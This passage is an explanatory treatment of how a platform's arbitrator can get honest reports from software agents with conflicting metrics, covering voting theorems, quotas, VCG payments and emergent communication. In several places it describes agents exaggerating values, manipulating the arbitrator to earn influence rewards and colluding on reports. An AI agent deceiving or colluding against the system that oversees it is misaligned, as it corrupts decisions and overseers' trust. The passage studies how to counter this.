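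Managers exaggerate to headquarters because it coordinates their decisions more closely than they would like. They exaggerate more when coordination matters more, because headquarters then brings their decisions even closer together. Managers exaggerate less to each other as the need for coordination grows, because each becomes more willing to listen. Suppose λ is 0.75 and a manager's true local condition is 10. When the need for coordination, δ, is 1, the manager would like headquarters to believe the condition is 12.9 and the other manager to believe it is 17.4. When δ is 4, the manager would like them to believe it is 14.2 and 15.7, respectively.

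Biased managers always tell headquarters more than they tell each other, but headquarters also needs the information more, because a manager who decides locally already knows the local condition. The paper's formulas give the following losses, as a fraction of the total variance in local conditions.

| Own-division weight λ | Need for coordination δ | Headquarters decides | Divisions decide | Full information |
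|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.421 | 0.420 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.460 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.166 | 0.158 | 0.143 |

Alonso and colleagues prove that biased divisions do better on their own than under headquarters whenever λ is below 17/28, or about 0.61, however much coordination matters. The divisions also do better on their own with any bias if δ is small enough. Headquarters does better only when both the bias and the need for coordination are large. The first row of the table shows that the divisions' advantage can be tiny, and it partly depends on their being alike and deciding at the same time. If one division decides first, headquarters does better for any given bias once coordination matters enough.

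These results assume that headquarters cannot commit to a rule for using the reports. If it could, the revelation principle would apply and centralisation would never do worse than delegation.

Alonso and colleagues knew of no statistical test of their predictions, but they found supporting cases in business history. Before 1918, managers at General Motors received a share of their own division's profits, and some could gain by acting against the company's interests. Under Alfred Sloan, the company left most decisions to the divisions and set up committees where they could exchange information. It also introduced bonuses based on both divisional and company-wide profits. Sloan considered the bonuses almost as important as the committees in making decentralisation work.

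### Can learning agents find a common language?

The theory describes which messages would be credible once both sides understand them, but learning agents start with messages that mean nothing and have to give them meaning by trial and error. As of 2021, machine-learning researchers had reported only failures when they trained competing agents to communicate with standard reinforcement learning.

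*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) showed that the failures could be avoided. It adapted the sender-receiver game by placing the two agents' targets on a circle. The angle between the targets measures the conflict, from 0° when the agents want the same thing to 180° when they want opposite things. Agents with partly opposed interests learned to communicate, but they communicated less as the angle grew, and communication broke down near 120°. This matches the theory's broad prediction that agents convey more when their interests are closer.

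The paper also distinguishes communication from manipulation, in which a sender influences the receiver for its own benefit at the receiver's expense. In a negotiation game where earlier selfish agents had failed to use a free message channel, the paper found that communication emerged only if both agents benefited from it. A slight change to the game was enough to make this happen.

Researchers have studied fully competitive settings much less. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, suggests that meaningful communication may not emerge in them. But when teams compete, the agents within each team still share a goal. *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020) found that competing against a similar team helped agents develop a language faster and use it more accurately in new situations.

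A platform that trained agents to send messages would need to check that the messages affected what their recipients did. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found agents whose messages accurately indicated what they would do next but had no effect on the other agent. Judging by the messages alone, an observer would have concluded that the agents were communicating. One test is to silence an agent and see whether the others behave differently. Some researchers have used the size of this effect as a training reward, which improved coordination and raised the agents' collective reward. On a platform with conflicting metrics, however, an agent could also earn that reward by manipulating the arbitrator. The platform would have to compare its own results with and without the messages, because an agent that persuades the arbitrator to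 choose A instead of B has influence but leaves the platform worse off.

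## Can a decision rule secure honesty without payments?

An arbitrator that announces a rule in advance and sticks to it has more influence over the agents than one that does whatever seems best after hearing them. But if it can't pay the agents, it can reward honesty only through the decision itself. Two old theorems about voting show how little this achieves in general, and each practical way around them has a drawback.

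### An impossibility result for arbitrators

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, treated the parts of a learning system as voters with conflicting goals. They proved that with three or more actions, no arbitration rule meets all of the following conditions, as Simpkins and Isbell list them:

- **Universality:** the rule can handle any set of agents.
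- **Unanimity:** if every agent prefers an action, the rule picks it.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how the rule compares two actions doesn't depend on a third.
- **Scale invariance:** rescaling one agent's values doesn't change the choice.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no agent always gets its way.

Adding up the values, as in the running example, meets every condition except scale invariance. Variance voting is unaffected by scale but violates independence, which is why adding the unwanted video F changed the winner from B to C.

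The proof relies on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, Arrow asked which voting procedures have the properties that might be expected of them. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one overall ranking. With three or more options, a rule that satisfies unanimity and independence must have a dictator, whose ranking always prevails.

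Arrow's theorem is about rankings, but scale invariance makes it apply even though the agents report numbers. Suppose the watch-time agent values A at 10 and B at 7. Subtracting 7 and dividing by 3 turns these values into 1 and 0, and a similar rescaling does the same for any pair in which A is ahead. If rescaling can't affect the result, and the values of other videos can't affect how A compares with B, the rule can use only the fact that the agent values A above B. It therefore works from rankings alone.

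The rescaling has to include moving the zero point. If all values were positive and agents could change only their units, an arbitrator could meet all five conditions by multiplying the values. In the running example, the products are 10, 42 and 16, and B wins whatever the units. But adding 20 to each of the like agent's values, which doesn't change what it wants, makes the products 210, 182 and 56, and A wins.

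Rankings leave out information that the platform needs. If B were worth only 3 for watch time and 2 for likes, both agents would rank the videos as before, but the totals for A, B and C would be 11, 5 and 10, so A would be best.

An owner who knows how much watch time a like is worth can drop scale invariance. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives a good argument for using a weighted sum in that case, taken from the economist John Harsanyi. If the agents and the system all choose consistently between gambles, and the system is indifferent whenever all the agents are, then the system's values must be a weighted sum of theirs.

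Even then, a sum can go wrong if the agents discount the future at different rates. In Pitis's example, a system chooses between work and play each day. Work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5. Working forever is worth 3.00, and playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.20, so the system plays today. It faces the same choice every day, so it plays forever, which is worth only 1.00. Pitis avoids this by letting the rewards depend on what the system has already done, which takes one extra parameter per objective.

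### Independence doesn't make agents honest

The theorem of Bhat and colleagues would hold even if every agent were honest. An agent can affect the choice by misreporting its preferences even when the rule satisfies independence, contrary to what Simpkins and Isbell claim. The sum rule satisfies independence because it compares A and B using only their own values, yet the watch-time agent can get A by reporting 10, 0, 0. Multiplying the values also satisfies independence, and a report of 10, 1, 1 changes the products to 10, 6 and 8, so A wins again.

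Independence stops an agent from changing how A compares with B by lying about C, but the agent can still lie about B.

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved a theorem about honesty. Suppose a rule always picks a single option, at least three options can win, and the agents may rank the options in any order. If honesty is every agent's best choice whatever the others report, the rule is a dictatorship, in which one agent always gets its favourite.

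Asking for numbers instead of rankings doesn't help. If two lists of numbers implied the same ranking but led to different winners, the agent would send whichever list led to the winner it preferred. A truthful rule can therefore depend only on the ranking.

*Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001) proves both theorems with almost the same argument. It first shows that if a rule is truthful and every option can win, the rule never picks an option when there is another that every agent ranks higher. The rest of the proof is short for two agents and three videos.

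Suppose the watch-time agent ranks the videos A, B, C and the like agent ranks them B, A, C. Both prefer A to C, so the rule picks A or B. Say it picks A. Now change the like agent's ranking to B, C, A. The rule can't pick B, because then the like agent could get B in the original case by claiming this new ranking. It can't pick C either, because both agents prefer B. So it picks A, which the like agent now ranks last.

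The like agent ranks A last, so if any other report from it led to a different video, it would send that report instead. A truthful rule must therefore choose A whatever the like agent reports. This means the watch-time agent can always get A, so the rule must give it A whenever A is its favourite.

Repeating these steps with other pairs of videos shows that the watch-time agent has the same power over B and C. If it didn't, the like agent would have that power over one of them, and the rule couldn't satisfy both agents when the watch-time agent's favourite was A and the like agent's favourite was that video. If the rule had picked B at the start, the like agent would have been the dictator instead.

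With more agents, Reny finds the dictator by moving one option to the top of each agent's ranking in turn until the outcome changes. *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (Nipkow, 2026) gives computer-checkable versions of two proofs of Arrow's theorem and derives the theorem about honesty from them.

For the platform, a dictatorship means always showing A, for a total of 11, or always showing C, for a total of 10. But the theorem doesn't cover rules that use lotteries, agents with a limited range of preferences, honesty in the weak sense, or payments, which give agents something to care about besides the winner.

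### An arbitrator with its own goal

Bhat and colleagues suggested accepting a dictator but making it a special module that serves the whole system. Simpkins and Isbell's Arbi-Q is a version of this idea in which an arbitrator learns which agent to obey. The arbitrator needs its own reward and may also have to see the whole situation, in which case splitting up the learner reduces the amount to be learned by much less. In the bunny task, a single learner has to estimate a value for each of four moves in 15,625 situations, or 62,500 values. An arbitrator that sees everything and chooses between two agents still has to estimate 31,250 values.

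Making the arbitrator the dictator avoids the theorem of Bhat and colleagues, but it doesn't guarantee honesty. In Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem, the dictator must be one of the agents that send reports, and the arbitrator isn't. If the reports can lead to three or more outcomes and no reporting agent always gets its favourite, some agent will sometimes gain by lying. An arbitrator that relied only on its own observations would be safe from lies, but it couldn't use the agents' private information.

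### Drawing an agent at random

The arbitrator can also draw an agent at random and show its favourite. An agent's report matters only if the arbitrator draws that agent, and then an honest report gets it exactly what it wants. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) recounts Gibbard's 1977 result that rules of this kind are the only lotteries that are truthful and never pick an option when another would be better for everyone.

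In the running example, an even draw shows A or C half the time each and never shows B, for an average total of 10.5. The loss is larger when a compromise suits both agents almost perfectly. If each agent valued its own favourite at 10, B at 9 and the other agent's favourite at 0, B would have a total value of 18, but the draw would always pick a video with a total of 10.

Ties create another difficulty. If the chosen agent is indifferent between several videos, the arbitrator can let a second randomly drawn agent choose among them. This keeps the agents honest, but they may all prefer a different lottery to the one this procedure produces.

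### Taking the median

Suppose three teams must agree on how much weight the platform gives to watch time, and they want 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If the arbitrator uses the mean, the weight is 0.533, and the third team can raise it to 0.567 by asking for 1.0 instead of 0.9. If the arbitrator uses the median, the weight is 0.5 whether the third team asks for 0.9 or 1.0.

The third team could change the median only by asking for less than 0.5, which would move the weight further from what it wants. Likewise, the first team could change it only by asking for more than 0.5. The second team already has its ideal weight. The argument assumes that each team's preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that it has one ideal point and likes an option less the further the option lies from that point in either direction.

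Groups can't gain by lying under the median rule either. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains that with single-peaked preferences, any rule that deters lies by individuals also deters lies by groups. For example, the second and third teams could raise the weight together, but only if the second asked for more than it wanted.

The economist Hervé Moulin worked out in 1980 which other rules have this property. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) states the result for rules that treat all agents alike and never pick an option when another would suit everyone better. Such a rule is truthful exactly when it is a *generalised median*. With *n* agents, the owner fixes *n* − 1 points in advance, adds them to the agents' ideal points and takes the median of all the points. In the example, fixed points at 0 and 1 give the ordinary median of 0.5, two at 0 give the lowest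 request, and two at 0.3 give 0.3.

This works in the running example because both agents' preferences are single-peaked when the videos are in the order A, B, C. With two agents, the owner fixes one point. If that point is B, the arbitrator takes the median of A, B and C and shows B, for a total of 13. Neither agent can gain by lying. But the owner must choose the fixed point before knowing the agents' values. The rule would still pick B if B were worth only 3 for watch time and 2 for likes, because it ignores how strongly each agent prefers its favourite.

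*Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) notes that if preferences aren't single-peaked, and agents can rank the options below their favourite in any order, the median rule still produces an answer but honesty is no longer always best. If the third team still wants 0.9 but would rather have 0.2 than 0.5, which it regards as a useless compromise, it can get 0.2 by asking for it.

Even with single-peaked preferences, agents may not realise that honesty is best. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016) shows that the median isn't "obviously" truthful with three or more agents. Depending on the others' reports, an agent that honestly asks for 0.5 may get 0.2, and one that falsely asks for 0.3 may get 0.5. To see that lying never helps, the agent has to compare its two options against the same reports from the others. A rule that picks the lowest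 request is easier to understand, because the arbitrator can raise the weight from 0 and stop as soon as any agent asks it to.

### Rationing claims over many decisions

An agent that faces many decisions can concede some in exchange for getting its way on others. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) showed that an arbitrator can use this trade-off to get honest reports by limiting how often an agent may make each claim.

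Suppose the watch-time agent and the like agent prefer different videos for each of 100 requests. For each agent, a request has a 20% chance of being important. Having its preferred video shown is worth 5 points to an agent if the request is important to it, and 1 point otherwise. The arbitrator aims to favour the agent that has more points at stake and toss a coin when the stakes are equal.

If the agents can mark as many requests as they like, both mark all 100 as important and a coin toss settles every decision. Suppose instead that each agent must mark exactly 20. A mark raises the agent's chance of winning a request by 50 percentage points, from 50% to 100% if the other agent hasn't marked that request and from 0% to 50% if it has. A mark is therefore worth 2.5 points on an important request and 0.5 on an ordinary one, so the agent does best to mark the important ones first.

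| Rule | Expected total for both agents |
|---|---|
| Unlimited marks, and both agents mark everything | 180 |
| Exactly 20 marks each | about 238 |
| Unlimited marks, and both agents are honest | 244 |

The quota doesn't reach 244 because the number of important requests varies. An agent with 24 important requests has to leave four unmarked, and an agent with 16 has to mark four ordinary ones. On average, the quota forces each agent to misreport about 3 of its 100 requests. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the proportion of forced lies shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of decisions. With 10,000 requests and 2,000 marks, about 0.3% of reports would be forced lies.

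A quota can also limit the false report in the running example. Suppose the watch-time agent's true values are 10, 0, 0 for half of the requests and 10, 7, 2 for the other half, while the like agent always honestly reports 1, 6, 8. Without a quota, the watch-time agent always reports 10, 0, 0, and the platform gets A every time, for a total value of 1,100 over 100 requests. If the watch-time agent may report 10, 0, 0 only 50 times, it will save those reports for the requests where they are true, since getting A instead of B is worth 10 points to it there and only 3 on the others. The platform then gets A 50 times and B 50 times, for a total value of 1,200.

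Jackson and Sonnenschein's theorem covers any target rule that is efficient, meaning that no other rule would give one agent more on average without giving another less. A quota requires each agent to make each possible claim as often as it is expected to be true. As the number of decisions grows, there is an equilibrium in which almost every report is honest, and every equilibrium gives the agents close to what the target rule would. An agent that is as honest as the quota allows also gets close to this amount whatever the others do, and groups gain almost nothing by colluding. With more than two agents, this requires an extra check that replaces suspiciously coordinated reports with random ones.

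Efficiency matters because it prevents an agent from gaining by swapping its reports between two requests, which it could do while still meeting its quota. The other agents would see the same mix of reports and be no worse off on average. If the swap helped the agent, building it into the target rule would help one agent without hurting the others, so the original rule couldn't have been efficient.

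The original paper defined an almost honest agent as one that tells as few lies as the quota allows, but with three or more possible claims an agent may prefer to tell more. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected this with an example like the following. An agent must ask for news, sport and music once each, but it wants news, news and sport, in that order. It could lie only once by asking for news, music and sport. But if getting music in place of news would be terrible, it will ask for news, sport and music, which takes two lies. The theorem still holds with a looser limit on the number of lies, and the correction makes no difference when there are only two possible claims, such as important and ordinary.

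The arbitrator must know in advance how often each claim is true to set a quota. With a quota of 20, an agent with 40 important requests can't mark half of them, and an agent with only five puts 15 marks on ordinary requests. The theorem also assumes that each agent knows its own values, and that values are independent across requests and between agents. If the same requests were always important to both agents, the total would be 180 with or without the quota. But the arbitrator doesn't need to compare one agent's values with another's, because the quota makes each agent weigh its own requests against each other.

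Quotas can help even in trade between one buyer and one seller, where payments fall short. If the seller's value for each object is equally likely to be any of five amounts, the quota makes the seller assign each amount to a fifth of the objects. With a quota over many trades, nearly all the worthwhile ones go through. Both sides have to accept or reject the whole package, because a trader that could leave individual trades might lie about some and then withdraw from the ones that turned out badly.

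Requests on a video platform arrive one at a time, so an agent has to decide whether to use a mark before it sees later requests. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the method still works if there are enough decisions and the agents are patient enough, since an impatient agent would use its marks too early.

*Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) studies a more flexible kind of ration. Each buyer gets a fixed budget of credits to spread over several items, and putting more credits on an item gives a better chance of winning it. Buyers pay no money and can't save credits, trade them or use them elsewhere, so putting more on one item leaves less for the others.

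### Sharing a scarce resource over time

Agents may also exaggerate how much of a limited resource they need. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the charity GetUsPPE received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment in three weeks and had to rely on what health facilities said they needed. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) studies this problem without payments. A planner visits agents one after another, announces a rule, hears each agent's request and allocates part of the remaining stock. Each agent wants as much as it needs and is worse off with more, so its preferences are single-peaked.

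Honesty is an agent's best strategy exactly when the rule works like a fixed menu. The planner decides which amounts are available, and each agent gets the one that suits it best. The simplest menu is a cap. With a cap of 30 boxes, an agent that needs 10 asks for 10 and gets 10. An agent that needs 50 gets 30 whether it asks for 50 or 500, so it has no reason to exaggerate.

Salamat and colleagues prove that when there are two agents and surplus stock does the first one little harm, a well-chosen cap is the best truthful rule. If surplus does it a lot of harm, leaving a gap in the amounts on offer can be better. In one example, the planner offers the first agent any amount up to 0.071 units or exactly 0.176. Because 0.176 is far too much for an agent that needs 0.1, it settles for 0.071, which leaves more for the second agent. The planner's fairness score is about 0.37, compared with 0.35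 under the best cap.

Salamat and colleagues also simulated a planner announcing the rule that would be best for honest agents when the agents exaggerate. When the stock was 40% of expected need, the average gap between the resulting fairness score and the score with honest agents was 36.4%. The gap was smaller when stock was very scarce, because the rule then limited even large requests, and when it was plentiful, because agents could get what they needed honestly. The best truthful rule recovered part of the loss, but to use it the planner must know how each agent's needs are distributed and how costly surplus is.

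A planner that deals with the same agents repeatedly can combine menus with something like a quota. In *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* (2024), the planner tracks how much future benefit it has promised each agent. An agent that claims a high need can get more now in exchange for a smaller promise, so exaggerating leaves it with less later.

Exaggeration may also take effort, such as the work of preparing a misleading application. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (Li and Qiu, 2026) finds that a planner who cares about both the agents' welfare and who gets the resource should sometimes use a lottery. In one case with two agents and one item, the planner holds a lottery if both agents are in a middle range of merit, and otherwise gives the item to the one with the stronger application. Agents in the middle then have no reason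 to exaggerate, and those at the top don't need to exaggerate as much to stand out. But the item sometimes goes to the less deserving of two middling agents, and the strongest agents still exaggerate somewhat.

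## Can payments make honest reporting each agent's best choice?

Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem assumes that agents care only about which option wins. If the arbitrator can also pay or charge them, honesty can be every agent's best choice without a dictator. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, studied a problem much like the platform's. Each unit of a company has its own manager, and head office makes decisions that affect all the units. Head office needs the managers' information, but a manager who cares only about their own unit's profit may gain by lying.

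Groves considered two familiar ways to pay managers. Paying a wage only to managers who made the right decision requires head office to know what that decision was, which it can't know without honest reports. Profit sharing requires head office to know only the company's total profit, but everyone loses when one manager makes a mistake. Under Groves's alternative, each unit keeps its own profit, receives a payment equal to the profit head office expects the other units to earn based on the reports, and pays a fixed charge.

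On the platform, the arbitrator would show the video with the highest reported total and pay each agent

*R*(*x*) − *h*

where *x* is the video shown, *R*(*x*) is the sum of the other agents' reported values for it, and *h* is any amount that doesn't depend on the agent's own report.

Let *v*(*x*) be the agent's true value for video *x*. The agent ends up with *v*(*x*) + *R*(*x*) − *h*. It can't change *R* or *h*, so it wants the arbitrator to show the video with the highest *v*(*x*) + *R*(*x*). The arbitrator shows the video with the highest sum of the agent's report and *R*(*x*). If the agent reports *v*, these sums are the same, so no other report can lead to a better video for the agent. The argument doesn't assume that the other agents are honest, so the rule is truthful in the strong sense.

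Groves's own theorem is slightly weaker, with honesty best for each manager when the others also behave as they should. The condition is needed because managers also make decisions within their units, and head office's forecast of the other units' profits is right only if those managers decide well. The strong form holds on the platform because the arbitrator carries out the decision itself.

### Charging agents for the harm they do

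With *h* at zero, the arbitrator would pay the watch-time agent 6 and the like agent 7 for showing B, a total of 13. Edward Clarke's version avoids this by setting *h* to the highest total the other agents could have had without this one. The arbitrator then never pays the agents. Instead, each agent pays its externality, the loss that its influence on the decision imposes on the others. These payments are usually called *VCG*, partly after William Vickrey, whose 1961 auction is a special case. In that auction, the highest bidder wins the item and pays the second-highest bid, because that is what the item was worth to the runner-up.

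In the running example, the like agent alone would choose C and get 8. With the watch-time agent present, the arbitrator shows B and the like agent gets 6, so the watch-time agent pays 2. The watch-time agent alone would choose A and get 10. It gets 7 from B, so the like agent pays 3. The table shows what each agent would end up with if it made each video win while the other agent reported honestly.

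| Video shown | Watch-time agent: value − charge | Like agent: value − charge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 − 7 = 3 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| B | 7 − 2 = 5 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| C | 2 − 0 = 2 | 8 − 8 = 0 |

The watch-time agent can still force A by reporting 10, 0, 0, but it would end up with 3 instead of 5. The like agent would end up with nothing if it forced C. The watch-time agent's results match its Wonderful Life rewards, because Clarke's payment is a difference reward that the arbitrator computes from reports instead of measured results.

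Ng and colleagues note that an agent whose values are never negative can't lose by taking part. In the worst case, the arbitrator ignores the agent and charges it nothing.

Honest reporting is always a best choice under this rule, but other equilibria exist. Suppose the watch-time agent reports 10, 0, 0 and the like agent reports 0, 0, 0. A wins and nobody pays. The watch-time agent gets its favourite for free, and the like agent could get C only by reporting more than 10 for it, and would then pay 10 for something worth 8. Neither gains by changing its report, so the platform again gets 11. This equilibrium is fragile, because the like agent loses nothing by returning to honest reports, and the watch-time agent would then have to pay 7 for A.

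### What a payment means for software

A payment need not be money. Groves suggested thinking of a manager's compensation as a "success indicator". For an agent that the platform trains, the payment is a term in the training reward. After the platform shows B, the trainer gives the watch-time agent a reward of 5 instead of 7, and over many decisions the agent learns to send reports that raise this reduced reward.

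An agent that the platform can't retrain might instead pay with credits from a limited budget, which it also needs to influence later decisions. Groves's proof requires one unit of payment to be worth exactly one unit of the metric to the agent, which may not be true of credits. If unspent credits expire at midnight, an agent with plenty left at 11 p.m. has no reason to save them and can exaggerate freely. An agent that has nearly run out may be unable to pay 7 for a video that is worth far more to it.

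Payments also don't fix the problem of mismatched scales. The rule is truthful, but it maximises the wrong sum. If the watch-time agent switches to units one-tenth the size, the arbitrator still wrongly picks A, and the agent willingly pays 7 for it.

### Where the surplus goes

Clarke's charges add up to 5 in the running example. The surplus hardly matters when one owner trains both agents, and Groves likewise saw no reason for success indicators to add up to any particular share of the company's profit. But if the agents belong to two firms, the firms together pay the 5 in real money and would want it returned.

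Returning the surplus to the agents can remove their incentive to be honest. Suppose the arbitrator splits it equally. With honest reports, the watch-time agent gets 7 − 2 + 2.5 = 7.5. If it reports 11 instead of 10 for A, B still wins, but the like agent's charge rises from 3 to 4. The surplus is now 6, so the watch-time agent gets 7 − 2 + 3 = 8, a gain of 0.5 from exaggerating the harm the like agent causes it.

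Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, recount two earlier results: any rule that always picks the best option and makes honesty a dominant strategy is essentially one of Groves's, and no refund scheme can make the payments under such a rule always add up to zero. Nath and Sandholm show that the second result still holds when the agents' values lie within a bounded range. They also show that if a deterministic rule is truthful and its payments do balance, it must have a "sink" agent, whose values it ignores when choosing and who receives what the others pay.

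A platform with no private information can collect the payments as the sink without making the decision worse, because it has no information for the rule to ignore. It is harder when nobody outside the group should get the money, as when airlines share out take-off slots among themselves (Guo, Markakis and colleagues, 2013). In such cases, a good rule keeps the payments as small as possible. The owner can also return a fixed amount to each agent, such as its share of last year's average surplus, provided the agent can't influence that amount. The payments then balance on average but not each time.

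*Incentives and Incomplete Information* (d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, 1979) showed how to balance the payments every time by requiring only the weak form of truthfulness. Each agent is paid what the others can expect to get, given its report, and the others share the cost.

Suppose the watch-time agent's values are either 10, 7, 2 or 10, 0, 0, and the like agent's are either 1, 6, 8 or 0, 0, 9. All four combinations are equally likely. The arbitrator picks the video with the highest total:

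| | Like agent: 1, 6, 8 | Like agent: 0, 0, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Watch-time agent: 10, 7, 2 | B | C |
| Watch-time agent: 10, 0, 0 | A | A |

If the watch-time agent reports 10, 7, 2, the like agent gets 6 or 9, and the watch-time agent receives the average, 7.5. If it reports 10, 0, 0, the like agent gets 1 or 0, and the watch-time agent receives 0.5. Likewise, the like agent receives 8.5 for reporting 1, 6, 8 and 6 for reporting 0, 0, 9. The agents pay each other these amounts, so with the original values the watch-time agent receives 7.5 and pays 8.5. The net transfer is 1 point to the like agent, with nothing left over.

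Suppose a watch-time agent values videos A, B and C at 10, 7 and 2. If it reports honestly, it expects 4.5 from the videos plus the 7.5 payment, or 12 in total. If it reports 10, 0, 0, it gets 10 from A plus a payment of 0.5, or 10.5 in total. It owes the like agent the same amount either way, so honesty is better. But if it has already seen the like agent report 0, 0, 9, honesty leads to C and gives it 2 + 7.5 = 9.5, while the false report still gives it 10.5. A shared log that reveals one agent's report before another reports would therefore undermine honest reporting under this rule, but not under Clarke's.

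D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet first prove their result for agents whose beliefs about one another don't depend on their own values, then extend it to a wider class of beliefs. The designer has to know those beliefs to compute the payments. The rule can also leave an agent worse off than if it had not taken part, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility result for a buyer and a seller who can refuse to trade.

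In that kind of trade, Groves payments produce a deficit. In Myerson's example, a seller values an object at $0 and a buyer values it at $100. To make both honest, the arbitrator charges the buyer the seller's value, $0, and pays the seller the buyer's value, $100, which somebody else has to supply.

### Which goals can payments support?

Groves's rule maximises the sum of the agents' values, but a platform may want something else. The economist Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 how little else is possible. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, state the theorem for three or more options, each of which can win, and agents whose values may be any numbers at all. If some payments make honesty a dominant strategy, the rule must pick the option *x* with the highest

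*λ*₁*v*₁(*x*) + … + *λ*ₙ*v*ₙ(*x*) − *κ*(*x*)

Each *v* is an agent's value, each *λ* is a fixed non-negative weight, and *κ*(*x*) is a fixed amount for each option *x*. Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan describe these rules as weighted VCG in *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem*.

The payments are easy to adjust for the weights. If watch time counts half, the totals for A, B and C become 6, 9.5 and 9, and B wins. The like agent still loses 2 points because of the watch-time agent's influence, but each of the watch-time agent's points now counts for only half as much, so the arbitrator charges the watch-time agent 4. It ends up with 3, compared with 2 if it had let C win and −4 if it had forced A.

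A rule that fits the formula can still give an agent with a weight of zero a reason to lie. Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky (2012), in *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains*, give the example of a rule that picks one agent's favourite and breaks ties by choosing whatever a second agent likes least. This rule fits the formula with a weight of zero on the second agent, but that agent would gain by lying about what it likes.

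Carbajal and colleagues interpret the fixed term as representing values that the agents' preferences leave out, such as the welfare of future generations. A platform could use it for viewers' welfare. If staff judge B to be misleading and subtract 4 from its total, the totals become 11, 9 and 10, and A wins. Honesty remains each agent's best choice as long as the charges include the same 4-point deduction. But the platform has to set the deduction without using the agents' reports, so it can't use the term to act on harm that only the agents know about.

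Many reasonable goals don't fit the formula. Suppose the platform wants to be fair and picks the video for which the lower of the two agents' values is highest. In the running example, the lower values are 1, 6 and 2, so it picks B. If the like agent's values were 10, 16 and 17 instead, the lower values would be 10, 7 and 2, and it would pick A.

No payments can make this rule truthful. While the watch-time agent's report stays the same, the like agent's charge can depend only on which video wins. If two reports led to the same video at different charges, the like agent would send the one with the lower charge, whether or not it was true. With values of 1, 6 and 8, the like agent prefers B to A by 5 points, so it accepts B only if B costs at most 5 more than A. With values of 10, 16 and 17, it prefers B to A by 6 points, so it accepts A only if B costs at least 6 more than A. The extra charge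 for B can't be both at most 5 and at least 6. Multiplying the values fails in the same way.

Viewers' welfare may not fit either. Suppose it rises with watch time for the first half hour and then falls. No fixed weight can then express how the best video depends on the watch-time agent's information. Payments could make the agent report minutes honestly under a rule that always favours more minutes or ignores them, but not under the rule the platform wants.

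This result covers only the strong form of truthfulness and needs at least three options. Carbajal and colleagues show that many more rules are possible with two videos, including one that shows the second video only if both agents prefer it. The theorem can also fail when values have limits, as they do on a platform that accepts only reports between 0 and 10. Mishra and Sen give an exception with two agents, three options and values between 0 and 1. But they prove that if the rule must also treat all options alike, weighted sums are the only possible rules, even with limits. A platform with no prior opinion about its videos therefore gains little from capping the reports.

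### Agents that misreport together

Clarke's charges stop an agent from gaining by misreporting on its own, but two agents that misreport together can protect each other from being charged. Suppose a third agent tracks complaints and values A, B and C at 0, −20 and 0. The true totals are now 11, −7 and 10, so the platform should show A.

The watch-time and like agents both report 100 for B and are otherwise honest. B wins with a reported total of 180. The watch-time agent pays nothing, because B would have won without it (100 − 20 = 80, against 8 for C). The like agent pays nothing for the same reason. They get 7 and 6, compared with 3 and 1 after charges if everyone is honest, and the platform gets −7 instead of 11. The complaints agent could still block B by reporting −190, but it would have to pay 189 to avoid a loss of 20.

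Neither colluding agent could do better by changing only its own report, so learning agents that reached this arrangement by chance could stay there without any agreement. But a deliberate agreement carries risks. If the like agent secretly returned to honest reports, B would still win and the like agent would still gain 6 and pay nothing, but the watch-time agent would have to pay 22. If both kept to the deal but complaints about B were worth −150, B would win with a total of 50, and the two agents would pay 58 and 60.

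Green and Laffont prove that, for any group size of two or more, no rule that picks the best option and makes individuals honest can also stop every group of that size from gaining by misreporting together. If the arbitrator knows who is colluding, though, it can treat the group as one agent. For example, a firm that owned both the watch-time and like agents would value the videos at 11, 13 and 10. If B were chosen, the firm would have to pay 20 for the harm to the complaints agent, so it would prefer A.

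Collusion becomes less profitable in large populations, though this helps little on a platform with three agents. Under assumptions that include normally distributed values, Green and Laffont show that as the population grows, small groups become very unlikely to gain more than any fixed amount per member. Members who can't talk to each other also have to guess how large their group is, because the best exaggeration depends on its size.

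Limits on reports are more useful here. If the arbitrator knows that the first two agents' values lie between 0 and 10 and rejects reports outside that range, those agents can raise B's total to at most 0. B could then win only in a tie, and each of the two would pay 10. They could still collude to lower their charges. For example, if the like agent reports 1, 0, 0, A wins as it should, but the watch-time agent pays nothing instead of 7.

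### When one agent knows what another one wants

So far, each agent has known its own values. Suppose instead that B is worth either 6 or 0 in likes, and only the watch-time agent can tell which, perhaps because it has data on who finishes similar videos. If the true value is 0, the totals are 11, 7 and 10, and the platform should show A.

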